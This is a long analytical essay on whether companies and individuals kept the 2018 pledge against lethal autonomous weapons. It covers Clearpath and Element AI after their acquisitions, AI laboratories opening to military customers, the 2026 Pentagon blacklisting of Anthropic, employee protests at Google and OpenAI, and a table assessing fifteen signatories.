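Clearpath Robotics, a maker of autonomous vehicles in Kitchener, Ontario, has a better record, though it promised less than some admirers suppose. In August 2014, when it had 56 employees, it declared that it would not make weaponised robots "that remove humans from the loop". Campaigners believed it was the first company to do so. In the same statement, reproduced in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), Clearpath said it would continue to supply autonomous systems to its military clients, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Those clients included the Canadian and US defence departments. In *A Military Robotics Company Says Killer Robots Are a Bad Idea*, Vice judged that the promise might not mean much.

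The pledge had some effect on who dealt with Clearpath. Ryan Gariepy, the co-founder who drafted the statement, told Morley in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy* that the company expected to lose some military contracts eventually, but had not expected many of the engineers who applied for jobs to take an interest in the policy. The pledge may therefore have helped with recruitment, which matters a great deal to a young robotics company. Gariepy also told Communitech, a technology hub in the same region, that militaries that wanted the robots for automated weapons tended to stay away because they knew Clearpath would refuse them follow-up contracts and support.

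Resale was harder to control. Gariepy said Clearpath had sold a robot to a university, which he believed had then lent it to a private company. "We had no control over this," he said. Clearpath could still withhold spare parts and repairs from such a user. A company whose AI model runs on a customer's classified network may not have even that leverage unless the contract provides for it.

In October 2022 Clearpath joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in a letter against attaching weapons to their robots. Fortune (2022) reported that they promised to review carefully how customers intended to use the machines, and asked others in robotics not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" such attachments. The promise to review customers is closer to an enforceable rule than the 2018 pledge, because a company can do the review before a sale.

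Rockwell Automation, an American industrial company, completed its purchase of Clearpath in October 2023 (Rockwell Automation, 2023), for a reported price of about US$600 million. Rockwell is not on the pledge's list of organisations. Clearpath's 2014 post about its stance on killer robots is still on its website and now carries Rockwell's name (Clearpath Robotics, 2014). Gariepy stayed on and became Rockwell's vice-president of robotics. In a 2026 interview with Scott, *Clearpath Robotics' Ryan Gariepy on killer robots and Canada's defence strategy*, he supported military robots and, to some degree, even weaponised ones, but insisted that a human must remain accountable for lethal force.

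That is compatible with the 2018 pledge, and no lethal autonomous weapon by Clearpath seems to have come to light. But it is Gariepy's own view, and it would go with him if he left the company. It is unclear whether Rockwell considers itself bound. Rockwell bought the firm mainly for robots that move goods around factories, so it may never have to decide.

Element AI, a Montreal company that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio co-founded, struggled to make money, and the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it in November 2020, little more than two years after the pledge. The Logic's *ServiceNow acquires Montreal tech flagship Element AI* reported that some employees received termination notices within hours of the announcement and that Element AI told staff their stock options were void. APMdigest's *ServiceNow to Acquire Element AI* reported that Bengio became a technical adviser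 to ServiceNow.

ServiceNow has not signed the pledge, and it sells to defence ministries. iTnews' *Defence turns to ServiceNow to aid ERP uplift* reported that Australia's Department of Defence had paid the company $62 million in less than a year, partly to help manage an upgrade of the department's business software. Canada's Department of National Defence has a contract for ServiceNow software from August 2025 to July 2027, according to CanadaBuys' *ServiceNow Network software renewal for Department of National Defence*. A company representative told The Logic that ServiceNow's Montreal research office develops 30 to 40% of the AI innovations the company adopts in its platform. Some of the work that began at Element AI may therefore now help both departments run their offices.

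ServiceNow has not broken Element AI's promise, because a help-desk system does not reasonably count as support for autonomous weapons. But the sale shows that an organisation's signature means little once the organisation has gone. ServiceNow took on the technology and some of the staff, and nothing in the pledge required it to take on the promise. Two other signers were also sold. The speaker maker Sonos bought Snips, a French voice-assistant company, in 2019, and the advertising group WPP bought Satalia, a British AI firm, in 2021. Neither buyer appears on the list, though neither is likely to make arms.

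### Rivals that had not signed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta never signed the pledge, and during 2024 all three loosened their usage policies to let American defence and intelligence agencies use their models, according to Computer Weekly. They still said they did not allow their AI to harm humans. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, to sell its model Claude to defence contractors, as Olson recounts. OpenAI, which had earlier banned the use of its models for "weapons development", formed a partnership with the defence contractor Anduril. Google removed its own prohibition in February 2025. Later that year Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all building prototypes for the Pentagon.

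A company that hosted a signatory therefore ended up in much the same place as companies that did not. Google moved last, perhaps because of the pledge, or because any return to weapons work was bound to attract attention after Maven. With only one signatory among the leading laboratories, we can't separate the two influences. OpenAI also had restrictions on weapons work before it dropped them, so a company didn't need to sign anything to have such rules.

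Competition is a plausible reason why the companies converged. Each firm that accepted military customers gave the others less reason to refuse, since they would lose the revenue without keeping AI away from the army. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that the leading companies were competing for significant financial gains in this market. Ten days after Google changed its rules on weapons, Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, though he was speaking of the technology in general.

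But the same sequence could have arisen without much rivalry between firms. The models had become far more useful to armies by 2024, and the companies were all responding to the same wars and the same large customer. Coulter's *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (2025) describes how reluctance to work with the military had faded across the industry since Maven. Politics may have affected the timing at Google, which changed its policy weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). But that cannot explain why rivals had begun to change their policies a year earlier.

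Clearpath's case only partly helps to decide between these explanations. The company kept its promise for years while doing business with armed forces, so having military customers does not necessarily lead a company to break such a promise. But it also sold robots to some 500 universities, and its military clients could buy nearly everything they wanted from it without asking for a lethal autonomous weapon. The AI laboratories were selling a single product that could be used for almost anything, to a customer that could get a similar one from a competitor.

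The convergence also weakened individual researchers' bargaining position. In 2018 a Google engineer who disliked military work could threaten to join a rival that did none, and Google had reason to worry about losing staff. By early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all open to defence customers, so an engineer who left Google over its new principles would face the same problem at any of them.

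## What employees of rival companies did together in 2026

By 2025 the leading American AI companies all had military customers but still disagreed about what those customers could do with their models. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon tried to end the disagreement by giving its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused. Within weeks, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had sided with Anthropic against terms their own employers were considering.

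### Two limits and a blacklist

Anthropic's model Claude was the first to enter the military's most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The company did not object to military work in general, but it wanted to keep two limits in its contract, barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons.

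The weapons limit was weaker than the 2018 pledge. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but opposed the weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in them. That objection could disappear as models improve, whereas the signers of the 2018 pledge held that nobody should ever delegate a killing to a machine. The limit also seems to have left the Pentagon free to use Claude to plan strikes that a person orders. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if Claude was used in the bombing of the Iranian girls' school, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

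Defence officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of deploying autonomous weapons quickly. They objected mainly to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, particularly during a technological race with China, and they feared that Anthropic might raise questions about a deployment at a critical moment. Anthropic denied that it would. The officials' worry was reasonable, since no commander wants to argue with a supplier about a contract during an operation. But if they really had no plans for either use, the limits would have restricted them little in the short run, so the dispute was largely about who would decide how the government used AI.

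In the last week of February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop the limits by 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th or be designated a "supply chain risk". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the label is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and that the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Anthropic kept the limits. The administration cancelled the company's government contracts, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

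Anthropic challenged both designations in court on 9 March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, provisionally blocked most of the government's measures that month. On 27 August she struck down one designation, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked an order by Hegseth that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

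On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

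Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Employees who ask their company to turn down a military contract are therefore asking it to risk much more than the contract's value. Google's managers did not face this risk in 2018, when they let Project Maven lapse.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On Thursday 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter. The organisers said they did not belong to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that each signer was a current employee of one of the two companies and let people sign anonymously.

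By 5:30 p.m. California time that day, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and said about half the signers had given their names. Nolan reported that the total was close to 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost a thousand.

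Four hundred people are about one in 500 of the nearly 200,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most Alphabet employees aren't involved in building AI models, so the share among those who are must have been a good deal higher.

The signers wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". These were Anthropic's two limits. The signers asked this only of the leaders, so the letter was not a refusal pledge.

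The signers also wrote that Pentagon officials were trying to divide the companies in negotiations by making each fear that the other would give in. They said this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and the letter was meant to remove that uncertainty.

This is a good plan if every company would prefer to refuse and worries only about being the one left out, because each then needs only reassurance about the others. But a company may prefer to sign while its competitors refuse, since it can then charge more and gain a large customer. Learning that the others will refuse makes signing more attractive to such a company. The letter gave executives better information about their rivals' staff, but it did not change what any company could gain by signing while the others refused.

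On that Thursday, OpenAI and Google could still conceivably have joined Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted them, but Axios reported that its model Grok was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon would have had to wait for a better model or make concessions. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic and would seek its own deal to put its models on classified systems.

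### A petition and a court brief

Google's AI staff also petitioned one of their own executives, chief scientist Jeff Dean. Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted the private petition and says that about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. The New York Times reported more than 100 signatures, according to The Decoder. The signatories asked Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop any deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for surveillance of American citizens or in autonomous weapons without human oversight. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they left foreigners out of the request to improve its chances. Turner now regrets conceding this before any negotiation.

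On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, employees of its competitors filed an amicus brief, which gives a court outsiders' views on a case. The non-profit Protect Democracy had put it together. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signers from Google and OpenAI. They gave their names, though Nolan notes that they signed in a personal capacity. The best known was Dean. Turner reports 18 signatures from Google DeepMind and claims to have recruited eight of the signers.

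The signers told the court that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI and other fields. As experts, they also vouched for the company's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. They wanted the judge to rule for Anthropic, but they made no promise about their own work. Nor did they have to think that Google or OpenAI should follow Anthropic's example, since a person can believe that the government must not punish a company for refusing a contract and still think the contract was reasonable to sign.

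Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, spoke on 25 February at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Turner asked from the audience what he would say to Google and OpenAI. Russell replied that it seemed to be up to them whether to take the same stand, but that the law should protect a company's right not to sell its product for a given purpose. He hoped to poll the association's members on a statement supporting Anthropic, if there was time. According to Turner, the poll never took place and the association published no statement, even in the two months before Google signed.

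Google did not file a brief of its own, although Turner sent its lawyers several memos suggesting one. Microsoft did.

### Turner's plan for Google

Turner first objected, in early February, to Google's sales to US immigration agencies, and took up the military contract when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Through March, senior managers told Turner that the leadership cared about these issues and would not accept "all lawful use" terms. Turner didn't believe them and circulated a memo predicting that Google would give in because of its past behaviour, large government business and legal exposure.

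The plan was for very few people to press Pichai very hard. Turner expected that a large group threatening to leave would break up, because Google could offer big retention bonuses to a few of the group's senior members and the rest would no longer know who was still committed. Turner therefore concentrated on Dean. Several senior employees signalled privately that if Dean took a firm stand with Pichai, they would too. This informal arrangement, which depended on Dean acting first, was probably the closest anyone at Google came to a joint refusal in 2026.

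Turner also wrote a 25-page framework for Dean to propose to Pichai. It barred Google's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets "without appropriate human control over each engagement", and from turning bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not already under investigation. The Pentagon could still use the AI for missile defence and logistics. If officials insisted on "all lawful use" language, Google would ask to see the legal memoranda behind each intended use and would decline the uses that broke its rules. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any case in which executives had overruled the review body.

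Unlike the 2018 pledge, the framework would have set a standard for human control that applied to components as well as finished weapons, and assigned named people to decide whether a particular use met it. Its weakness was that the Pentagon was unlikely to accept it, having just blacklisted a company for insisting on less. Turner accepts that officials would have rejected the framework, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

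Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, who replied that two senior policy staff should evaluate the framework. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Google signed before then. These details come only from Turner, who doesn't quote private conversations, so Hassabis and Dean may have done more than outsiders can see.

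In the final days before the deal, Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatures, including those of over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, and Turner puts the final number above 600. The employees warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Refusing all classified work would solve this problem, because checking whether Google has a classified contract is much easier than finding out what happens under one. It would also keep Gemini out of harmless classified work, and Turner, who signed, thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place but that this was better than having no line.

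### What the companies signed

OpenAI announced its contract on 27 February, within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. In his memo the previous evening, Altman had said he would ask for terms covering every use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. A source told Axios that OpenAI also wanted to keep its models in data centres instead of aboard weapons, to continue updating its safety systems, and to have researchers with security clearances track how the military used the technology.

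These precautions are useful, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon connected to it. OpenAI said its contract protected the same red lines that Anthropic had defended. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach as "safety theater". The open letter had asked leaders to refuse certain demands but had not specified what contract terms would count as refusal. OpenAI's leaders could therefore say they had done what their employees wanted, though many of the signers presumably disagreed.

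Google's contract of 27 April is easier to assess. According to the report of the deal that Turner quotes, its "should not" clause covers domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and specifically mentions target selection. In a contract, "shall not" normally creates an obligation, while "should not" usually states an expectation. The agreement also denies Google a veto and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner considers these terms weaker than OpenAI's. Google never announced the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

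The Pentagon also made agreements with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said it would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier. He called the new agreements a statement of the companies' support for the armed services in all lawful uses.

The Pentagon's contracts with several suppliers were a setback for anyone who hoped to influence the military by refusing work. In February the Pentagon relied on Claude for its most sensitive work, so it was hard to replace Claude when Anthropic refused. With several suppliers under contract, a refusal by any one of them would matter much less. Anthropic's stand thus gave the Pentagon a reason to add suppliers, although a prudent buyer would probably have wanted more of them anyway.

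Anthropic had not signed the 2018 pledge but gave up its contracts over autonomous weapons. Google accepted a clause on such weapons that it could not enforce, even though its subsidiary DeepMind had signed the pledge.

### The people who left

Few people are known to have resigned over the contracts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics since November 2024, left because of the company's Pentagon deal. Nolan reported that she described surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation as "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

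Turner resigned from Google over the deal and knew of only one other person who had done the same, René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass" and planned to work his notice from mid-June until August.

Three departures are few compared with the nearly 900 signatures on the open letter, though others may have left quietly, since people seldom explain a resignation in public. They also seem few compared with the 2019 survey, in which 42% of the researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation took it up. The comparison with the survey is a little unfair, because its question was about a project to build such weapons, whereas Google and OpenAI sold general-purpose models that an employee could hope the Pentagon would use for something else. The 42%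 also included people who would only threaten to resign, and nobody can count threats made in private.

The resignations probably did little to hinder the contracts. Kalinowski worked on hardware and Mayrhofer on phone security, so neither was a leading researcher on the models that the Pentagon was buying. Turner's own plan was based on the assumption that Google could easily spare an ordinary research scientist.

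### Whether the protests had any influence

The best evidence that employees influenced the Pentagon is the New York Times article of 18 March about why officials were reluctant to rely on Google after it withdrew from Maven. A former official told the newspaper that the recent court brief had made some officials more concerned by reminding them of the earlier protests. Turner thinks the brief contributed to a snag in the negotiations.

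If this is right, a protest by Google's staff still affected a customer's view of the company eight years later. The article mentioned the brief, which had 37 names, but the passages Turner reproduces don't mention the open letter, which had more than twenty times as many signatures. Officials who want to know whether a supplier will remain committed may learn more from its chief scientist's signature than from those of hundreds of employees, half of them anonymous.

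But this evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and Google signed its contract less than six weeks after the article appeared. The officials' doubts seem to have delayed the deal at most. They may even have made its terms worse from the protesters' point of view. A customer who fears that a supplier will back out has good reason to limit the supplier's say, as the clause denying Google a veto does. This connection is only a guess, because nobody has reported that officials asked for the clause for this reason.

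Neither the employees' open letter nor their brief can have caused Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's contest for technology to control autonomous drone swarms by voice. Google notified the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, two weeks before the letter and almost a month before the brief. Its submission had been among the successful ones, and it pulled out after its ethics review.

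The withdrawal suggests that Google's reviewers could stop a project whose connection to weapons was obvious. Their decision may have been easier than that of the executives who later signed the classified contract, because a company of Google's size loses little by leaving a prize contest. The timing also suggests that Google still cared about autonomous weapons to some degree after it removed the prohibition from its principles in 2025. Yet in April, two months after turning down the swarm project, it sold a general-purpose model that a customer might use for similar ends.

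The brief may have had some influence in court. When Lin blocked the government's measures in March, she noted that many of the outside briefs described harm to the public interest, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. But she did not single out the employees of Google and OpenAI, and her main reason was the Pentagon's records, which showed it had acted partly because of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press".

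Employees may also have influenced OpenAI's position. On the evening that the open letter began to gather signatures, Altman told his staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI then tried to write some limits into its contract. He said that the company had long held these views, and he may have been worried about customers as much as employees. But OpenAI depends on a small number of sought-after researchers, so he had an obvious reason to reassure them.

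The employees' clearest demand was that Google and OpenAI take the same position as Anthropic, but within two months both companies had agreements with the Pentagon. Even the success of 2018 looks smaller in retrospect. Google's employees kept their company out of Maven for a time, but Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone-imagery work that Google had given up, according to Nolan.

This does not show that staff pressure is useless. In 2018 Google's managers weighed one contract against the anger of thousands of employees. In 2026 they also had to consider what the government had just done to Anthropic, and almost all the employees who objected were still coming to work. Executives could see the government carrying out its threat, while the staff had not said what they would do if ignored, so the government's threat was bound to count for more.

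### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 a larger group of employees from competing laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case this becomes necessary. This time Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the employees' letter. It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web reported on it in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,200. The signers included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

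The signers worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They saw "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond what people can handle, but they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now.

The July letter attracted so many senior people because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could sign it with their company's support, and no company had to give up a customer. Employees who signed in February were opposing a deal that their employer was negotiating, and about half the early signers withheld their names. The breadth of support in July shows that people at rival laboratories can agree publicly about a danger, but it is little evidence of what they would give up to avoid it.

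A sensible argument for asking the government first is that competitors could overtake a laboratory that slowed down alone, and only a government or a binding agreement can restrain all of them at once. The signers of the 2018 pledge reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons, but they also made a promise about their own conduct until a law was passed. The July signers did not ask anyone, including themselves, to stop any work in the meantime.

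## Whether individual signatories kept the 2018 pledge

The share of signatories who have kept the pledge is unknown. The Future of Life Institute publishes their names, but its pledge page mentions no audit of their later work, and signatories don't have to report whether they have kept it. Outsiders can follow only the few whose jobs are prominent enough to get press coverage.

This section covers the first fifteen individuals on the published list, because picking cases from the news would favour scandals. They aren't typical signers. The first five are DeepMind's three founders, Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, and people who run companies and laboratories have had far more opportunity to break the pledge than a university lecturer. The cut-off is also arbitrary. It excludes Jay Yagnik, a Google vice-president, who is sixteenth, and Anca Dragan, who is twenty-second. Dragan signed as a Berkeley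 professor and now heads AI safety at Google.

In the table, "consistent" means that a person's known conduct fits the pledge on both the narrow and the broad reading of "support". "Disputed" means that the conduct fits, or may fit, the pledge on the narrow reading, but there is a serious argument that it breaches the pledge on the broad one. "In conflict" would mean a breach on both readings. "Not checked" means that the table does not cover the person's later work, and is not evidence that they kept or broke the pledge.

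| Signatory | Relevant conduct since signing | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-wrote the 2025 post that dropped Google's prohibition on weapons; ran Google DeepMind when Google signed its classified contract | Disputed |
| Shane Legg | Stayed at Google DeepMind as a chief scientist after the contract | Disputed |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Now heads AI at Microsoft, which also has a classified agreement with the Pentagon | Disputed |
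| Elon Musk | His companies accepted "any lawful use" terms and entered a contest for drone-swarm software | Disputed, and the nearest to a conflict |
| Jeff Dean | Opposed autonomous weapons in public; stayed at Google for some three months after the contract, then left | Disputed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed a 2025 call for an international prohibition | Consistent |
| Ryan Gariepy | Kept Clearpath's policy against killer robots; supports military robots if a human is accountable for lethal force | Consistent |
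| Stuart Russell | Campaigned for a ban and signed the 2025 call | Consistent |
| Jaan Tallinn, Bart Selman, Toby Walsh, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Meredith Whittaker, John Hering, Alex Sobel | | Not checked |

Nobody in the table has clearly broken the pledge. All five disputed cases concern what a company sold rather than a weapon the signatory is known to have designed. The case against Suleyman is the weakest of the five, because it is unclear whether Microsoft's agreement covers the models his own group builds.

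Bengio and Russell count as consistent because the 2018 pledge requires signers to stay out of certain work and doesn't require them to comment on anyone else's. Alexander Turner criticises both in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He asked them to speak up in February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason, and Russell spoke at the Paris conference but issued no statement afterwards. Five months earlier, both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 300 people asked for an international prohibition on certain uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks they endorsed the principle and then went quiet at its first real test, which may be a fair complaint about two leading campaigners.

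The complaint also rests partly on private conversations that only Turner has described. Turner says readers can't verify these accounts and should weigh them accordingly. The same caution applies to much of what outsiders know about Dean and Hassabis.

### Musk's companies and the drone contest

Musk has the most known business with the Pentagon of anyone in the sample, and most of it falls outside the pledge. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), his company SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security launch programme in 2025. Launching a spy satellite serves the military, but people wouldn't ordinarily call it support for weapons that choose whom to kill.

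SpaceX's AI business is harder to excuse. SpaceX owns xAI, one of the four AI companies that took on Pentagon work in 2025, and xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" terms by February 2026. In July 2026 SpaceX was also negotiating to provide the Pentagon with data-centre capacity for running AI models, according to *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026).

These dealings put Musk in at least as awkward a position as Google's senior scientists, and he can't say that someone above him made the decision. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, stated that Musk would be able to control the outcome of any matter requiring shareholder approval, including the election of a majority of the board.

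Elon Musk has come closest to the work named in the pledge through the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. The contest called for an "orchestrator", a program that turns a commander's spoken or typed order into instructions for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Companies would advance through increasingly difficult trials, and those that did well would move straight to further contracts. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) named SpaceX and xAI among the competitors, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder added that OpenAI was working only on the voice controls, while xAI was working on the entire project.

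Whether such a program makes a lethal autonomous weapon depends on how much of the targeting the commander leaves to the software. If the order is to destroy a particular gun, the commander has chosen the target, but if the order is to stop anyone from crossing a river, the software must work out whom to attack.

The Pentagon's announcement, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), is compatible with both. It quotes a general who wants commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language, which sounds like the river example. But he also insists that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. A commander who understands an attack has not necessarily approved it, but at least has a chance to call it off. The announcement also says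 the software will affect the fleet's "lethality", so competitors could tell that the drones were not only for reconnaissance.

On the narrow reading, Musk broke his promise only if his companies were building something meant to choose human targets, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether they were. On the broad reading, the case against him is strong. A program that coordinates armed drones makes autonomous attacks easier, even if its first version waits for a human to name each target, and the owner of a company that builds the whole system almost certainly knows this.

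The best evidence in Musk's favour is that a rival, Anthropic, also submitted a proposal to the contest. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), it did so while fighting to keep autonomous weapons out of its own contract. Anthropic presumably believed it could build a voice-controlled swarm and leave a person in charge of the killing. Google withdrew from the same contest after an ethics review. If companies that had thought hard about the question came to different answers, entering the contest can't by itself be an obvious breach.

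But Anthropic was insisting on a limit on how the Pentagon could use its model, whereas xAI had agreed to terms without one. If officials later wanted the swarm to pick its own targets, Anthropic would have had grounds to object, while xAI would have had few.

Musk has since taken on an advisory role as well. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a new command for robotic warfare and a separate commission on the future of war, Project Meridian. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Elon Musk joins Pentagon project to study the future of warfare* (2026) reported that Musk was joining the commission. Its four-paragraph founding document calls on the United States to "dominate" new ways of fighting and lists AI and autonomy first, according to Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*. A signer who urged the Pentagon to build weapons that hunt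 people by themselves would be supporting their development, but a signer could also use the same seat to argue for human control. Whether Musk is supporting such weapons in this role depends on his advice, which the public may never learn.

### Turner's case against staying at Google

By Turner's argument about Google's scientists in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a signer supports lethal autonomous weapons by staying at Google and continuing to improve its AI while knowing that Google sells it, without binding limits, to a military that wants those weapons. The argument does not depend on any drone contest.

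Turner describes three honest alternatives to keeping one's name on the list and saying nothing. A signer in this position can explain publicly how staying in the job is consistent with the pledge, say plainly that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit.

The pledge contains none of these duties, and explaining a breach doesn't undo it. If staying in the job counts as support, a signer who stays and publicly explains why is still supporting the weapons. The three courses are better understood as a standard of honesty for people who have made a public promise and whose situation has changed. That standard is quite undemanding, since two of the courses allow the signer to keep the job.

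Turner asked more of Dean in particular. According to an article in Transformer, Turner believed the pledge required Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed. While planning the campaign, Turner had reasoned that Dean would have to quit if an "all lawful use" deal went through. The pledge's text does not directly support either demand. Threatening to leave is a bargaining tactic, and the pledge does not require anyone to bargain with their employer. It would require Dean to quit only if all work at Google on its AI models counted as support, which is the point in dispute.

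The argument is strongest for people like Dean because he was one of the leaders of Gemini, the model that Google sold. It weakens for people further from the model. An employee who maintains Google's maps or cooks in its canteen also helps to keep the company profitable, but it would be absurd to say that every such employee supports lethal autonomous weapons. The broad reading needs a threshold for how large and direct a contribution must be, and neither Turner nor the pledge provides one, though Dean would probably meet any threshold.

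### What can be said for the people who stayed

Of the several replies to Turner, only the narrow reading would mean that the signers kept their promise. The others are reasons why a decent person might stay at Google anyway.

On the narrow reading, Dean, Hassabis and Legg did nothing that the pledge forbids. They worked on a general-purpose model, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put it into a lethal autonomous weapon. Google's contract also states that the system isn't intended for such use without human oversight. The narrow reading fits the pledge's words "participate in", but it fits "support" only if supporting a weapon means helping with that particular weapon, which the text leaves unclear.

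This defence, though, makes the pledge easier to keep when the employer doesn't insist on knowing how its technology is used. Turner guesses that Google installs its own servers inside a classified government network with no connection back to the company, so nobody at Google can read the military's requests. If so, Google's scientists will probably never find out if Gemini has helped to choose someone to kill, and on the narrow reading a signer who doesn't know about a forbidden use can't be knowingly helping with it. People who promised to hold themselves to "a high standard" can hardly have meant their pledge to depend on how little their employer tells them.

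Hassabis argues that democratic values may not prevail in a more dangerous world, and that Google should therefore work with democratic governments. The pledge leaves a good deal of room for this, since it doesn't forbid signers to help an army with logistics, cybersecurity or missile defence. But it makes no exception for lethal autonomous weapons held by democracies. The signers agreed that the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine", and described the weapons as destabilising for "every country". A signer who now thinks democracies need these weapons has changed their mind, as people reasonably do when the world changes, and should take the second of Turner's courses and say so.

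Hassabis may not have changed his mind, since he has argued for working with governments but not specifically for autonomous weapons. But his argument doesn't explain why Google accepted a contract without a binding limit on such weapons.

Hassabis has also given a more general reason for distrusting fixed rules. Turner quotes a passage from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, in which Hassabis recalls trying to negotiate safeguards with Google and concluding that "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because the lines will probably be in the wrong places. He was talking about a safety charter, not the pledge, but the pledge is also a bright-line principle that he helped to create years in advance, so he might now regard it the same way.

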